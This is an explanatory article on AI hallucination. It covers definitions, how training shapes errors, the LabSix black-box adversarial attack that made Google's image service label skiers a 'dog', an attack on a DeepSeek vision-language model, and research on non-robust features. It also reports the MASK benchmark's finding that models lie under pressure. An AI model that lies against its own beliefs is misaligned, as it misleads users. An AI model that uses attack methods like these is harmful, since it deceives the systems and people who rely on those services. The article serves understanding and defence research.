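# Hallucination in language and vision models, and how it arises from training

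## What a hallucination is and how models learn from data

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a plausible false output that a model presents as fact. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts to fit many examples, called training data. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model that is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. The model might name Haruki Murakami and add that his novels explore alienation and surrealism. The winner was Jon Fosse, but the remark about Murakami's novels is accurate. As is typical of hallucinations, the true part makes the false part easier to believe.

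The words "presents as fact" exclude answers that express uncertainty. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that an answer such as "I don't know" or "I am not sure but maybe" warns the reader, whereas a confident wrong answer gives no cue to check it. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought hallucination and expressed uncertainty should stay separate, but only four reported having separated them. A published "hallucination rate" may therefore include openly hedged answers.

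An output can be false because it contradicts the prompt, meaning the text or image that the user supplied, or because it contradicts the world. Researchers call the first kind an intrinsic hallucination. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an article that says US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and a machine summary that says 2021. The Murakami answer is the second kind, since the prompt contained nothing about the winner. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind extrinsic, but Ji and colleagues use that term for anything the source neither supports nor contradicts, which includes some true statements.

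The two standards can also conflict. Suppose a passage says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked where he lives answers that he is fictional and has no address. Someone testing summaries would mark this answer wrong, but someone testing general knowledge would not. Liu and colleagues want every test to state what counts as the truth, what the model could see, and which source takes priority when sources conflict. An output is then a hallucination if at least one claim in it is false under those rules.

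Kim and colleagues further divide errors by where they come from. They ask a model the same question with different wording, instructions and sampling settings. If any version produces the right answer, the information was in the model, and they call the error a "semantic illusion", after the mistake people make when they answer "two" to the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. If every version produces a confident wrong answer, they call the error a confabulation and suspect that the model lacks the fact or can't retrieve it. The label can change with more attempts, because another paraphrase can always produce a right answer, but in their tests about ten paraphrases gave fairly stable results.

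### Lies, copied errors and engineered errors

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that differs from what the speaker believes, made so that the listener will accept it. To test a model for lying, they first put it under pressure, for instance by asking for a press statement that would benefit from a falsehood. They then ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief, which leaves open whether models believe things as people do. They count the statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicts that belief, and they count a wrong belief as an inaccuracy, a category that includes hallucinations. Across 27 models, more training computation correlated with higher accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty (−0.60). *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) makes a similar distinction,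 reserving "lying" for false answers to questions for which the model has the true answer, when something in the prompt rewards falsehood.

Copied errors are harder to separate from hallucinations. If the Ebola article itself had printed the wrong year, a summary that repeated it would be faithful to its source and still false. The same happens on a larger scale in training, because web text contains misconceptions and a model that reproduces them has learned its data accurately. Kalai and colleagues call this "garbage in, garbage out". A reader of a chatbot's answer cannot tell a copied error from an invented one, and a count of false outputs will include both, but only the copied error has a source that someone could in principle find. A common alternative definition restricts hallucination to output with no grounding in the training data or the prompt, which excludes copied errors.

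Other errors are caused deliberately with adversarial examples, which are inputs that a person has altered, usually slightly, to make a model misread them. For example, an image-labelling service scored an altered photograph of two skiers as a dog. Liu and colleagues exclude such errors from their definition of hallucination. More debatably, they also exclude cases where a model has some internal sign of uncertainty but its training has pushed it to sound sure. Kalai and colleagues treat those confident guesses as the central case. Most tests count these guesses together with the errors that Liu and colleagues do call hallucinations, because the two look the same in a model's output.

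### Three kinds of system

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Karpathy (2015) sorts models by the shape of their inputs and outputs, which makes it easier to see how each can fail. A classifier takes an input of fixed size, such as an image, and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. It can rank "dog" above "person", but it cannot produce a label that is not on the list.

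A captioning model takes an image and writes a sentence about it, one word at a time. Each new word depends on both the image and the words already written, so common patterns in language influence the caption. Researchers call this influence the language prior, which is what a model predicts from text patterns alone, before it uses the image or document it is given.

A language model takes text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. This division into tokens can make it hard for a model to count letters. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model receives the word as chunks such as D, EEP, SEE and K, not as eight letters. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1.

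### From counting words to training a network

A language model can get next-token probabilities by counting. Suppose the training text contains "Paris is in France" three times and "Rome is in Italy" once. A simple language model counts how often each word follows another. The word "in" always follows "is". "France" follows "in" three times and "Italy" follows it once, so after "in" the model gives "France" a probability of 75% and "Italy" 25%. To write, the program draws a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. If it starts from "Rome", it will produce the false sentence "Rome is in France" three times out of four, even though every sentence it learned from was true.

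The model fails here because its context is too short to include "Rome" when it predicts the word after "in". Counting what follows all three words, "Rome is in", fixes this. Trigram models, which dominated the field in the 1980s and 1990s, look back two words, which is still too few. Kalai and colleagues give the example of two openings, "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same words with "He". Both end in "out of", so a trigram model cannot tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, and it must be wrong at least half the time across the pair. But the number of possible contexts grows quickly with their length. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word contexts, and almost none of them will ever appear in the text. The toy model, for example, has no count for "Madrid is in".

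A neural network replaces the table of counts with a calculation. It turns each token into a list of numbers, uses its weights to combine the lists for the whole context, and produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers, so what the network learns from sentences about Paris and Rome also affects its predictions about Madrid. The network can therefore continue sentences that nobody has written before, and it gives every token a probability in any context, whether or not the training text contained the answer.

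Karpathy works through the arithmetic with letters instead of words. The training text is "hello" and the vocabulary is h, e, l and o. After the letter h, a network at the start of training might give raw scores of 1.0 to h, 2.2 to e, −3.0 to l and 4.1 to o. A step called softmax raises a constant (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives o a probability of 84% and e 13%. The correct letter is e, so the computer calculates how to change each weight to raise the score for e and lower the others, then shifts every weight a tiny amount in that direction. The score for e might be 2.3 next time. The computer repeats this until the predictions fit the text. The network also has to keep some information about earlier letters, because the first l in "hello" is followed by another l and the second by o.

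### Pretraining, post-training and calibration

Pretraining is the same procedure on a very large body of text, much of it from the web. For each stretch of text, the penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to what the text contained, and training lowers the average penalty. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so if a false belief is common on the web, giving it a high probability lowers the penalty. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text in the manner of its sources.

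Base models tend to be calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. Kalai and colleagues use the standard comparison with a weather forecaster, where it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. They also explain how pretraining produces a limited form of calibration. If the model gives the group of all texts above some threshold probability more total probability than the group's real share of the training distribution, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the penalty. Training will tend to make this adjustment, which shrinks the gap.

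Calibration does not require knowledge, though. A model that assigns equal probability to every possible text passes this particular test without having learned any language. Similarly, a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be rainy.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it further on example conversations. Then, in reinforcement learning, people or other models rate its answers, and the training makes well-rated kinds of answer more likely. Post-training reduces some copied errors, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, but it also replaces the objective that kept the base model calibrated. OpenAI's published histograms for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement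 learning.

A model can also learn abstention, or declining to answer, during post-training. Abstention shows that not every system has to hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that uses a question-and-answer database and a calculator to answer a fixed set of questions, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but few people would want it as an assistant. The practical difficulty is getting a model to abstain on the right questions, which requires a usable signal of when it is likely to be wrong.

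A high score is not a measured probability of being right. In the "hello" example, the untrained network put 84% on the wrong letter. Programs that generate text also have a setting called temperature, which divides the scores before softmax. Halving it raises that 84% to 98%, although the network has learned nothing more. A classifier's percentages add up to 100 over the labels on its list, so one label can get a high percentage even when the image fits none of them. In a language model, the percentage describes how likely a token is to come next, not whether the finished sentence is true. The 75% for "France" after "Rome is in" reflected only the four sentences in that example. Fluency is even weaker evidence of truth, because current models write fluently whether they are right or wrong. The way to find out how often outputs with a score of 90% are right is to collect many of them, on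 the sort of input the model will receive in use, and check how many are correct.

### The word and its rivals

Computer vision researchers used "hallucination" in a positive sense before the word was applied to language models. Baker and Kanade (1999), in *Hallucinating Faces*, built an algorithm that combined two or three low-resolution images of a face into one with 16 to 64 times as many pixels, and described the added pixels as "in effect, hallucinated". In May 2015, after a language model trained on Wikipedia produced a Yahoo web address that did not exist, Karpathy wrote that "the model just hallucinated it". Machine translation researchers began using the word around 2017. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, applied it to translations "completely untethered from the source material".

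In March 2018 the magazine *Wired* extended the term to adversarial attacks on images, text and audio, which probably helps explain why deliberately engineered errors still appear in lists of hallucinations. Language Log's *AI hallucinations* (2018) pointed out in reply that Google's translation system produced fluent nonsense without any attack, when given random strings of vowels. By July 2021 the term had its present sense for chatbots. Facebook AI Research's *Blender Bot 2.0* (2021) said that earlier systems "hallucinate knowledge", meaning that they confidently state incorrect information.

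Many researchers dislike the word "hallucination". In psychology it means a perception without a stimulus, and a language model answering from its weights perceives nothing. The computer scientist Mary Shaw objects that the term treats software as a person and makes plain errors sound like quirks. "Confabulation", the clinical word for false stories that fill a gap in memory without intent to deceive, doesn't imply perception but still describes software in human terms, and Kim and colleagues think it fits only the errors that persist through every rephrasing. They also cite a survey in which about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication". The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue for "bullshit", in the technical sense of speech indifferent to truth. Liu and colleagues consider it unrealistic to replace "hallucination" now, and so far it has remained in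 common use.

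## The photograph of two skiers that was labelled a dog

In December 2017 LabSix, an independent research group run by students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published an image that people see as skiers but that Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service, labelled a dog. Four of its student members, Andrew Ilyas, Logan Engstrom, Anish Athalye and Jessy Lin, announced the result in *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* (2017) as the first attack of its kind on a commercial classifier.

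LabSix engineered the image to make Google's service label it "dog", a target chosen arbitrarily. The service returned a list of labels with scores, not a caption, and used no language model. For the original photograph, it returned several skiing terms, including "skiing" and "ski", and did not list "dog". Retellings often wrongly present the image as a mistake that an AI system made by itself, sometimes as a bad caption.

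### How LabSix made the image

An attacker who has a classifier's weights can calculate how each pixel affects the score for a label. The LabSix students did not have Google's weights, so they could only send in images and read the results, which listed at most ten of several thousand labels. This made the skier photograph a bad place to start, because "dog" was not among the labels returned for it, so the students had no dog score to raise.

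In *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) got around this by starting with a photograph of a dog. A program moved that image towards the skier photograph in small steps, adjusting the pixels to keep raising the "dog" score and backing off whenever the label dropped off the list. By the end, every pixel was close to the matching pixel in the skier photograph, so people saw skiers, but the service still returned "dog".

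The program found useful adjustments by sending the service many randomly changed copies of the image and comparing the scores. Ilyas told IEEE Spectrum that LabSix could still work out what each pixel contributed when it changed large groups of pixels at once instead of one at a time. LabSix estimated that this took 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier methods.

The 2017 paper also describes an attack with no target label, on a photograph of rifles. The program lowered the scores of all gun-like labels until they disappeared from the results. Morris (2017) reported in *How Google AI Was Tricked Into Thinking This Photo of Machine Guns* that the service then labelled the weapons a helicopter. Nobody had chosen that label, so it might reflect something the model learned in training, whereas LabSix chose the label "dog" for the skiers. The attack on the skiers did not need the model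 to have learned to associate snow with sled dogs.

### What the service returned

The service returned nine labels for the finished image: dog (91%), dog-like mammal (87%), snow (84%), arctic (70%), winter (67%), ice (65%), fun (60%), freezing (60%) and glacial landform (50%). People who retell the example usually mention only the first label.

Most of the other labels suit the real scene. The program was set to raise the score for "dog" but not to remove "snow", so the wintry labels remained. The model was still getting correct information from the same pixels that produced the wrong label, so the failure is narrower than "the AI thought the skiers were a dog" suggests. The labels also didn't contradict each other, since a dog in the snow is an ordinary thing to photograph.

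The skiing labels did disappear, but a missing label is weak evidence that a model found no sign of something. In *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems*, Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues (2020) found that the scores Google's service returned ran from 0.5 to 1.0, so "skiing" may have fallen below the cutoff. They also found that the service's separate function for detecting people found only 45.3% of the men and 25.8% of the women that human coders saw in photographs tweeted by members of the US Congress.

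The 91% is not the probability that the picture shows a dog. The nine scores add up to 634%, so they are not softmax probabilities, which would add up to 100% across all labels. They are not separate probabilities for each label either, because "dog-like mammal" scored lower than "dog", even though every dog is a dog-like mammal. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues wrote in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) that the scores "seem to be neither probabilities nor logits", logits being the raw scores before softmax. Google Cloud's documentation describes them only as confidence scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

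The scores are still informative for ordinary photographs. Schwemmer and colleagues showed people 9,250 of the tweeted images, each with a mixture of labels that the service had returned and labels taken from other images. A larger share of people agreed that a label applied when the service had given it a higher score. This relationship does not hold for the skier image because LabSix's program searched for pixel changes that raised the score, and such a search can produce a high score whatever is in the picture.

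### How often the attack worked

The skier image was a single demonstration, and LabSix published no success rate for Google's service. To measure one, the students attacked a classifier called InceptionV3, which sorts images into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs. They chose test images at random and gave each a random target label. An attack succeeded only if the classifier gave the altered image exactly that label. The 2018 paper reports results for three levels of access:

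| What the attacker could see | Success rate | Median number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label without a score | 90% | 2.7 million |

The first two rates come from 1,000 images each and the third from 100. Because the targets were random, these results are also evidence against the sled-dog theory. The method could make the classifier return almost any label for almost any photograph. Training explains why the classifier was vulnerable, but not why a particular altered image got a particular label. The classifier may have learned non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the right label in ordinary photographs but that tiny changes can reverse.

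Even without an attacker, InceptionV3 mislabelled roughly one in five photographs, with an accuracy of 78% on unaltered images. For those errors, it makes more sense to ask what in the training data led to the wrong label.

An adversarial image often stops fooling the classifier when rotated, because the changes were fitted to one exact arrangement of pixels. In the 2017 paper, LabSix made ten images that still worked when rotated by up to 30 degrees in either direction. On average, the classifier gave the target label for 95.7% of the rotated versions, but each image took about 3.8 million queries to make.

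### How an attack became a "hallucination"

Early press reports made clear that the error was deliberate. Morris's headline included the word "tricked", and Scientific American's *How to Hack an Intelligent Machine* explained that an algorithm had slightly changed the colour or brightness of every pixel.

The version that spread came from the journalist Tom Simonite, whose article on adversarial attacks appeared in *Wired* on 9 March 2018 under a headline about AI's "hallucination problem". He named Athalye as the image's creator. Read alone, however, his passage about the skiers seems to describe an ordinary mistake. He wrote that people will easily recognise "two men on skis", whereas Google's service labelled the image a dog with 91 percent certainty. The score matches the one in LabSix's paper, so this was probably the same image, which LabSix had put online for anyone to test. If so,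 the service was still mislabelling it eleven weeks after the announcement. A Google spokesperson told Simonite that the company planned updates to defend against such attacks.

In that article, "hallucination" meant something an attacker causes. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, most people encountered the word as a name for falsehoods that chatbots produce. In May 2023, Wikipedia's *Hallucination (artificial intelligence)* was mainly about chatbots, but it included the skiers as an example. Its citation of Simonite's article has an access date of 29 December 2022, which suggests that an editor added the example soon after ChatGPT's release. The passage still mentioned adversarial attacks, but it presented the score as a probability, with the image "91% likely" to be a dog.

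*What are AI Hallucinations?*, an All Things How guide for general readers, uses the skiers to illustrate the claim that a vision model can mistake an image for something else entirely. It credits Athalye with making the image but doesn't mention that it was an adversarial attack. A later section on adversarial attacks shows a cat that a classifier labelled "guacamole", an image Athalye also made. The guide therefore presents one of his engineered images as a spontaneous error and another as an attack.

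Image services did make unprompted mistakes at the time. In the same week as Simonite's article, Shane (2018) showed in *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep* that Microsoft's service captioned and tagged sheep in a landscape that contained none.

The reply to Simonite on Language Log, a linguistics blog, listed other simple inputs besides random vowels that had made Google's translation system hallucinate: the Vietnamese alphabet, a single Japanese character repeated many times, and random typing on a Thai keyboard. A reader added examples from normal, grammatical sentences. The system had translated the Hungarian for "beef shin" as "beetle bark", and in a sentence calling vizslas, a breed of dog, the aristocrats of the dog world, it had put "aquariums" in place of the dogs. The reader noticed that the system kept the right part of speech, replacing nouns with other nouns.

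Nobody chose "beetle bark" in advance, so it is reasonable to look for its cause in what the system had learned. The translation errors also fit the definition of hallucination better than the "dog" label does. Anyone can see from the photograph that the label is wrong, but an English speaker who knows no Hungarian has only a fluent translation, with no indication that it might be wrong.

Another commenter, who worked on Apple's voice assistant Siri, gave a reason to let a system guess. Siri sometimes treated background noise as a command, but the developers preferred this to ignoring a real command that Siri had not fully understood. The blog's author answered that a person who hears gibberish says something like "Excuse me, what did you say?" Abstaining in this way would have prevented many of the nonsense translations. It would have helped less with the skier image, because the attack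 had raised the score that a program would use to decide whether to abstain.

### Altered images and current models

In January 2018 a leading machine-learning conference announced that it had accepted 11 papers on defending against or detecting adversarial examples. Simonite reported that Athalye announced three days later that he had broken seven of them with Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley. Some of the details were disputed, but Battista Biggio, a security researcher not involved in the work, agreed that all these systems were vulnerable. He expected vision to be especially hard to protect because the natural world is so varied and images contain so many pixels. At that point the attacks had appeared only in laboratory experiments.

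Altered images can also mislead vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture in sentences. Unlike the service that LabSix attacked, these models contain a language model. In *DeepSeek on a Trip* (2025), researchers optimised images to make a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek report things that were not there. One altered image showed a desktop computer on a desk, but the model described a monitor displaying a skier in mid-air, surrounded by snow-covered rocks and trees. When asked directly, it answered that there was a skier and also described the desk as covered in snow. In another test, the model reported no steam engines in the original image, but after the alteration it described a museum exhibit with a vintage steam locomotive.

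As with LabSix's image, DeepSeek's model still reported some of the real content, in this case the computer. But Google's service had only listed "dog" and "snow", whereas DeepSeek's model combined the false object with the real one by putting the skier on the computer's screen. This makes the error more believable. Someone who reads the answer without seeing the picture can't tell whether an attacker caused the error or the model made it up unprompted.

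The DeepSeek experiment shows that the weakness outlasted the classifiers of 2017, but it covers one company's model from early 2025, so it cannot show how often altered images would mislead the much stronger models of late 2026. Those models' better results on ordinary pictures do not show that they resist altered ones, since Google's service labelled the original photograph of the skiers correctly but labelled the altered version a dog.

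## Why a classifier can learn patterns people cannot see

LabSix changed the skier photograph too little to alter what people saw, yet the changes raised the classifier's score for "dog". In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that ordinary photographs contain patterns that people can't see but that predict the right label. A classifier trained only for accuracy learns these patterns along with the visible ones, and an attacker can then alter them without changing what people see. Another possible explanation is that classifiers have blind spots, which better training would remove.

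### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number. One feature might measure how furry a picture looks, and another might measure a faint pattern of lighter and darker pixels. They scale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. For a task with two classes, they write the label *y* as +1 or −1. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

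E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ

where E means the average over the data. In words, the feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. A feature is γ-robustly useful if

E[inf *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ

where δ is a change to the image and "inf" takes the lowest value over all the changes an attacker may make. In words, the feature still points to the right class on average after the worst permitted change to every image. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second, even with γ set to zero.

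Suppose a classifier has to separate dogs (+1) from cats (−1) using two features, each of which is either +1 or −1 on ordinary photographs. The muzzle feature measures the shape of the animal's muzzle and has the right sign for 90% of photographs, so its usefulness, the average of label times feature, is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The texture feature measures a faint pattern across the whole image and has the right sign for 95%, so its usefulness is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. An attacker can shift the muzzle feature by at most 0.1 but the texture feature by 2. In the worst case, the attack lowers the muzzle's average to 0.7 and the texture's to −1.1, so the muzzle feature is robust and the texture feature is not.

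The texture feature can change so much because it adds up many tiny differences. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If a feature adds some of them and subtracts the rest, an attacker can change the total by about 31 by shifting each number by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and outputs "dog" if the total is positive. In the simplest form of training that Ilyas and colleagues describe, each step increases a feature's weight in proportion to the feature's usefulness, regardless of its robustness. The weights might therefore be 0.8 for the muzzle and 0.9 for the texture. A dog photograph with both features at +1 scores 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7. If an attacker lowers the muzzle feature to 0.9 and the texture feature to −1, the score becomes 0.72 − 0.9 = −0.18, and the classifier outputs "cat". People still see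 a dog because the muzzle has hardly changed.

Adversarial training is a defence that makes the worst permitted change to each training image before adjusting the weights. In this example, it would push the texture feature's weight to zero, and the classifier would still label the altered photograph "dog". But accuracy on ordinary photographs would fall from 95% to 90%, because the classifier would lose its most useful feature. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves, for a small network and artificial data, that the network mainly learns the non-robust feature under standard training and that adversarial training suppresses it.

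### Training on images with the wrong labels

The definitions alone don't show that real photographs contain useful, non-robust features. To find out, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set that looks wrongly labelled:

1. They trained a standard classifier on ordinary photographs.
2. They picked a target class for each training photograph. In one version the target was random. In the other it was always the next class on the list, so every dog became a frog.
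3. They altered the photograph slightly to make the classifier give it the target label. For the smallest images, the permitted change, spread evenly, would shift each colour value by less than 1% of its range.
4. They replaced the true label with the target, so a picture of a dog now had the label "frog".
5. They trained a new classifier on these altered and relabelled images only.
6. They tested the new classifier on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

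They did this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and with restricted ImageNet, which groups 203 ImageNet categories into nine classes such as dog, bird and fish. The new classifiers had the following accuracies on ordinary photographs:

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
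| Altered, with fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. With fixed targets, a classifier that learned from what people can see would do worse, because it would label dogs as frogs. Chance accuracy is harder to define for restricted ImageNet. Dogs make up 118 of its 203 categories, so a classifier that always answered "dog" could score about 58%. The altered training sets did not encourage that answer, since the dogs' labels had been changed too, but CIFAR-10 is still the clearer comparison.

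To make the original classifier label a dog photograph as a frog, the attack strengthened patterns it used to recognise frogs. The new classifier learned to associate those patterns with the label "frog", and it could then recognise real frogs because photographs of them contain the same patterns. If the attack had only exploited a quirk of the original classifier, learning that quirk would not have helped the new classifier on ordinary photographs.

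Ilyas and colleagues also repeated the experiment with an adversarially trained classifier in step 3, which should leave few non-robust features to exploit. With fixed targets on CIFAR-10, the new classifier learned the visible connection, giving the shifted label, such as "frog" for a dog, for 65.5% of ordinary photographs and the true label for only 5.8%. In the original version, the new classifier gave the shifted label for 16.2% and the true label for 43.7%, even though it could have learned the visible connection there too.

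Another possibility is that the alterations added faint traces of visible features. With random targets, dog-like shapes would start out unrelated to the label "dog", so strengthening them even slightly in the images with that label would create a connection. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a simple classifier on the altered CIFAR-10 images using only robust features. It scored 23.5% with random targets, so visible features explain at least part of the 63.3%. With fixed targets it scored 6.8%, which is below chance, so the 43.7% is better evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3%.

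Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that two initially sceptical researchers, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, each reproduced the effect. A third commenter, Eric Wallace, found that a new classifier can also learn from the mistakes another classifier makes without being attacked. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain this with an example in *Discussion and Author Responses*. If a classifier treats a green background as a sign of a frog, it may label a horse on grass "frog". A new classifier trained on that label can learn to connect green with frogs, which will help it recognise real frogs.

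### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Some adversarial examples do seem to result from quirks of one classifier. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, searched for changes to images that would make one classifier give a chosen wrong label while ten others, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, still gave the true label. The resulting images fooled the original classifier 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time. With an ordinary attack, 52.1% of the images also fooled a new classifier.

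When Nakkiran relabelled these special images and trained a new classifier on them, the classifier got only 2.5% of ordinary photographs right. It gave the shifted label to 75.9%, so it had learned what people would learn from the images. He also repeated the original experiment with an ordinary attack of the same type and got a weaker result than the 2019 paper. That classifier gave 23.7% of photographs their true label and 40.4% the shifted one. The 23.7% is still well above chance, but the visible connection had more influence than the hidden one. How much a classifier relies on non-robust features evidently depends on the network and the attack.

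Nakkiran also showed that a classifier can be fragile even when the data has no fragile pattern to learn. He used images that were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, and gave one in ten the wrong label. Sorting the images by whether they were light or dark would still work after very large changes to them. But a network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01, on a scale from −1 (black) to +1 (white). The same network was robust after a single pass through the data, so memorising the wrong labels had made it fragile.

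He also objects to the formal definition. For any robust feature, someone can construct a non-robust one that matches it on every real image and differs only on altered ones. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features by the paper's definition. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition is looser than the idea behind it, but point out that such artificial features would not produce their experimental result. An attack would flip only the useless part of the feature, and a classifier trained on the altered images would not learn to recognise real ones.

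In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues claim that fixing the quirks will not be enough, because an attacker can still alter the useful patterns. They say they never meant that all adversarial examples come from useful features, or that the dataset is the only cause. Nakkiran's results don't contradict their narrower claim.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how common each kind is in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They call the quirks "adversarial bugs" and identify them by showing each altered image to four more networks with the same design and training data. If the image barely affects those networks, it exploits something peculiar to the network under attack. By the loosest of three cut-offs, 64.3% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 exploited bugs when each colour value could change by up to one step on the usual 0-to-255 scale. The share fell to 14.5% at five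 steps and 0.2% at eight. As the permitted changes grow, attacks therefore shift from mostly exploiting bugs to mostly altering features that the networks share.

The two kinds also behave differently in training. Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment and got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. When they used images designed to be bugs, these figures fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, which is close to chance. They also tried a training method that favours weights that still perform well after small changes. It cut the share of bugs at one step from 64.3% to 27.8%, but an attacker could still alter the useful features with a change no larger than before.

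### Removing the non-robust features

If non-robust features make classifiers fragile, removing them from the training images should make ordinary training produce a less fragile classifier. Ilyas and colleagues couldn't remove them directly, so they used an adversarially trained classifier as a filter. For each photograph, they took another at random and adjusted its pixels until the filter's last internal layer responded to both in the same way. They then gave the adjusted image the first photograph's label. The features the filter used now matched the label, while the others came from the random photograph and should have been useless for predicting it. For comparison, they repeated the process with a standard classifier as the filter.

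| Training on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary images | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, images from the robust filter | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, images from the standard filter | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the images raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.5% to 48.2%, so the data matters, but adversarial training still did better. Later work makes the gap look larger. When Crawford and colleagues changed each colour value by up to eight steps, a classifier trained on images of this kind got 2.0% right, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. They found that the first classifier was again using non-robust features, which suggests that the filter had not removed them all.

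In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) question whether the hidden patterns are generally useful. They trained networks on both kinds of filtered image without labels, by matching two altered copies of the same picture, filling in missing patches, or removing added noise. They then trained a simple classifier on top of each network and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across these methods and training with labels was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

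This weakens the idea that photographs contain a hidden signal useful to any learner, but it doesn't contradict the relabelling experiment, which concerned classifiers trained with labels. The training method, as well as the data, therefore determines which invisible patterns a network learns.

### Explanations from inside the network and from geometry

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that adversarial examples may result from how networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if the features' directions in its internal space overlap, an arrangement called superposition. Raising one feature then slightly raises the others that overlap with it. In ordinary images few features are active at once, so this interference is small, but an attacker can raise many features slightly so that it adds up.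 For example, if 50 unrelated features each overlap with "dog" by 0.2, raising each by 0.1 raises "dog" by 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.

In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition generally made attacks more effective and that adversarial training reduced superposition. They had only indirect evidence from a real image classifier, because nobody can yet control its level of superposition. They argue that new classifiers could learn from the relabelled images because the attack had activated mixtures of features that were useful in themselves. Their explanation differs from the 2019 one mainly in attributing the fragility to the overlap between features rather than to the features themselves.

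*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examined all the images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, including ones that look like noise to people. Real photographs of one class vary in roughly 20 independent ways. The images that a standard CIFAR-10 classifier confidently assigned to a class varied in about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072. Such a set fills so much of the space of possible images that any picture is likely to be close to it. Across 18 networks, those with smaller sets withstood adversarial attacks better, but even the most robust networks had sets that varied in far more ways than real photographs do.

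This geometry would explain why a small change to a photograph of skiers could get it labelled "dog", and why an attacker can get almost any image classified under almost any label. By itself, it doesn't explain why new classifiers trained on the relabelled images learned to recognise real animals. The geometry is a result of training, and non-robust features may be part of how training produces it.

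### Errors in unaltered photographs

The same hidden patterns may cause some mistakes that nobody engineered. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard classifier with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. The standard classifier was more accurate overall, but it misclassified 2,140 photographs (4.3%) that the adversarially trained one classified correctly. These were about 18% of the standard classifier's errors.

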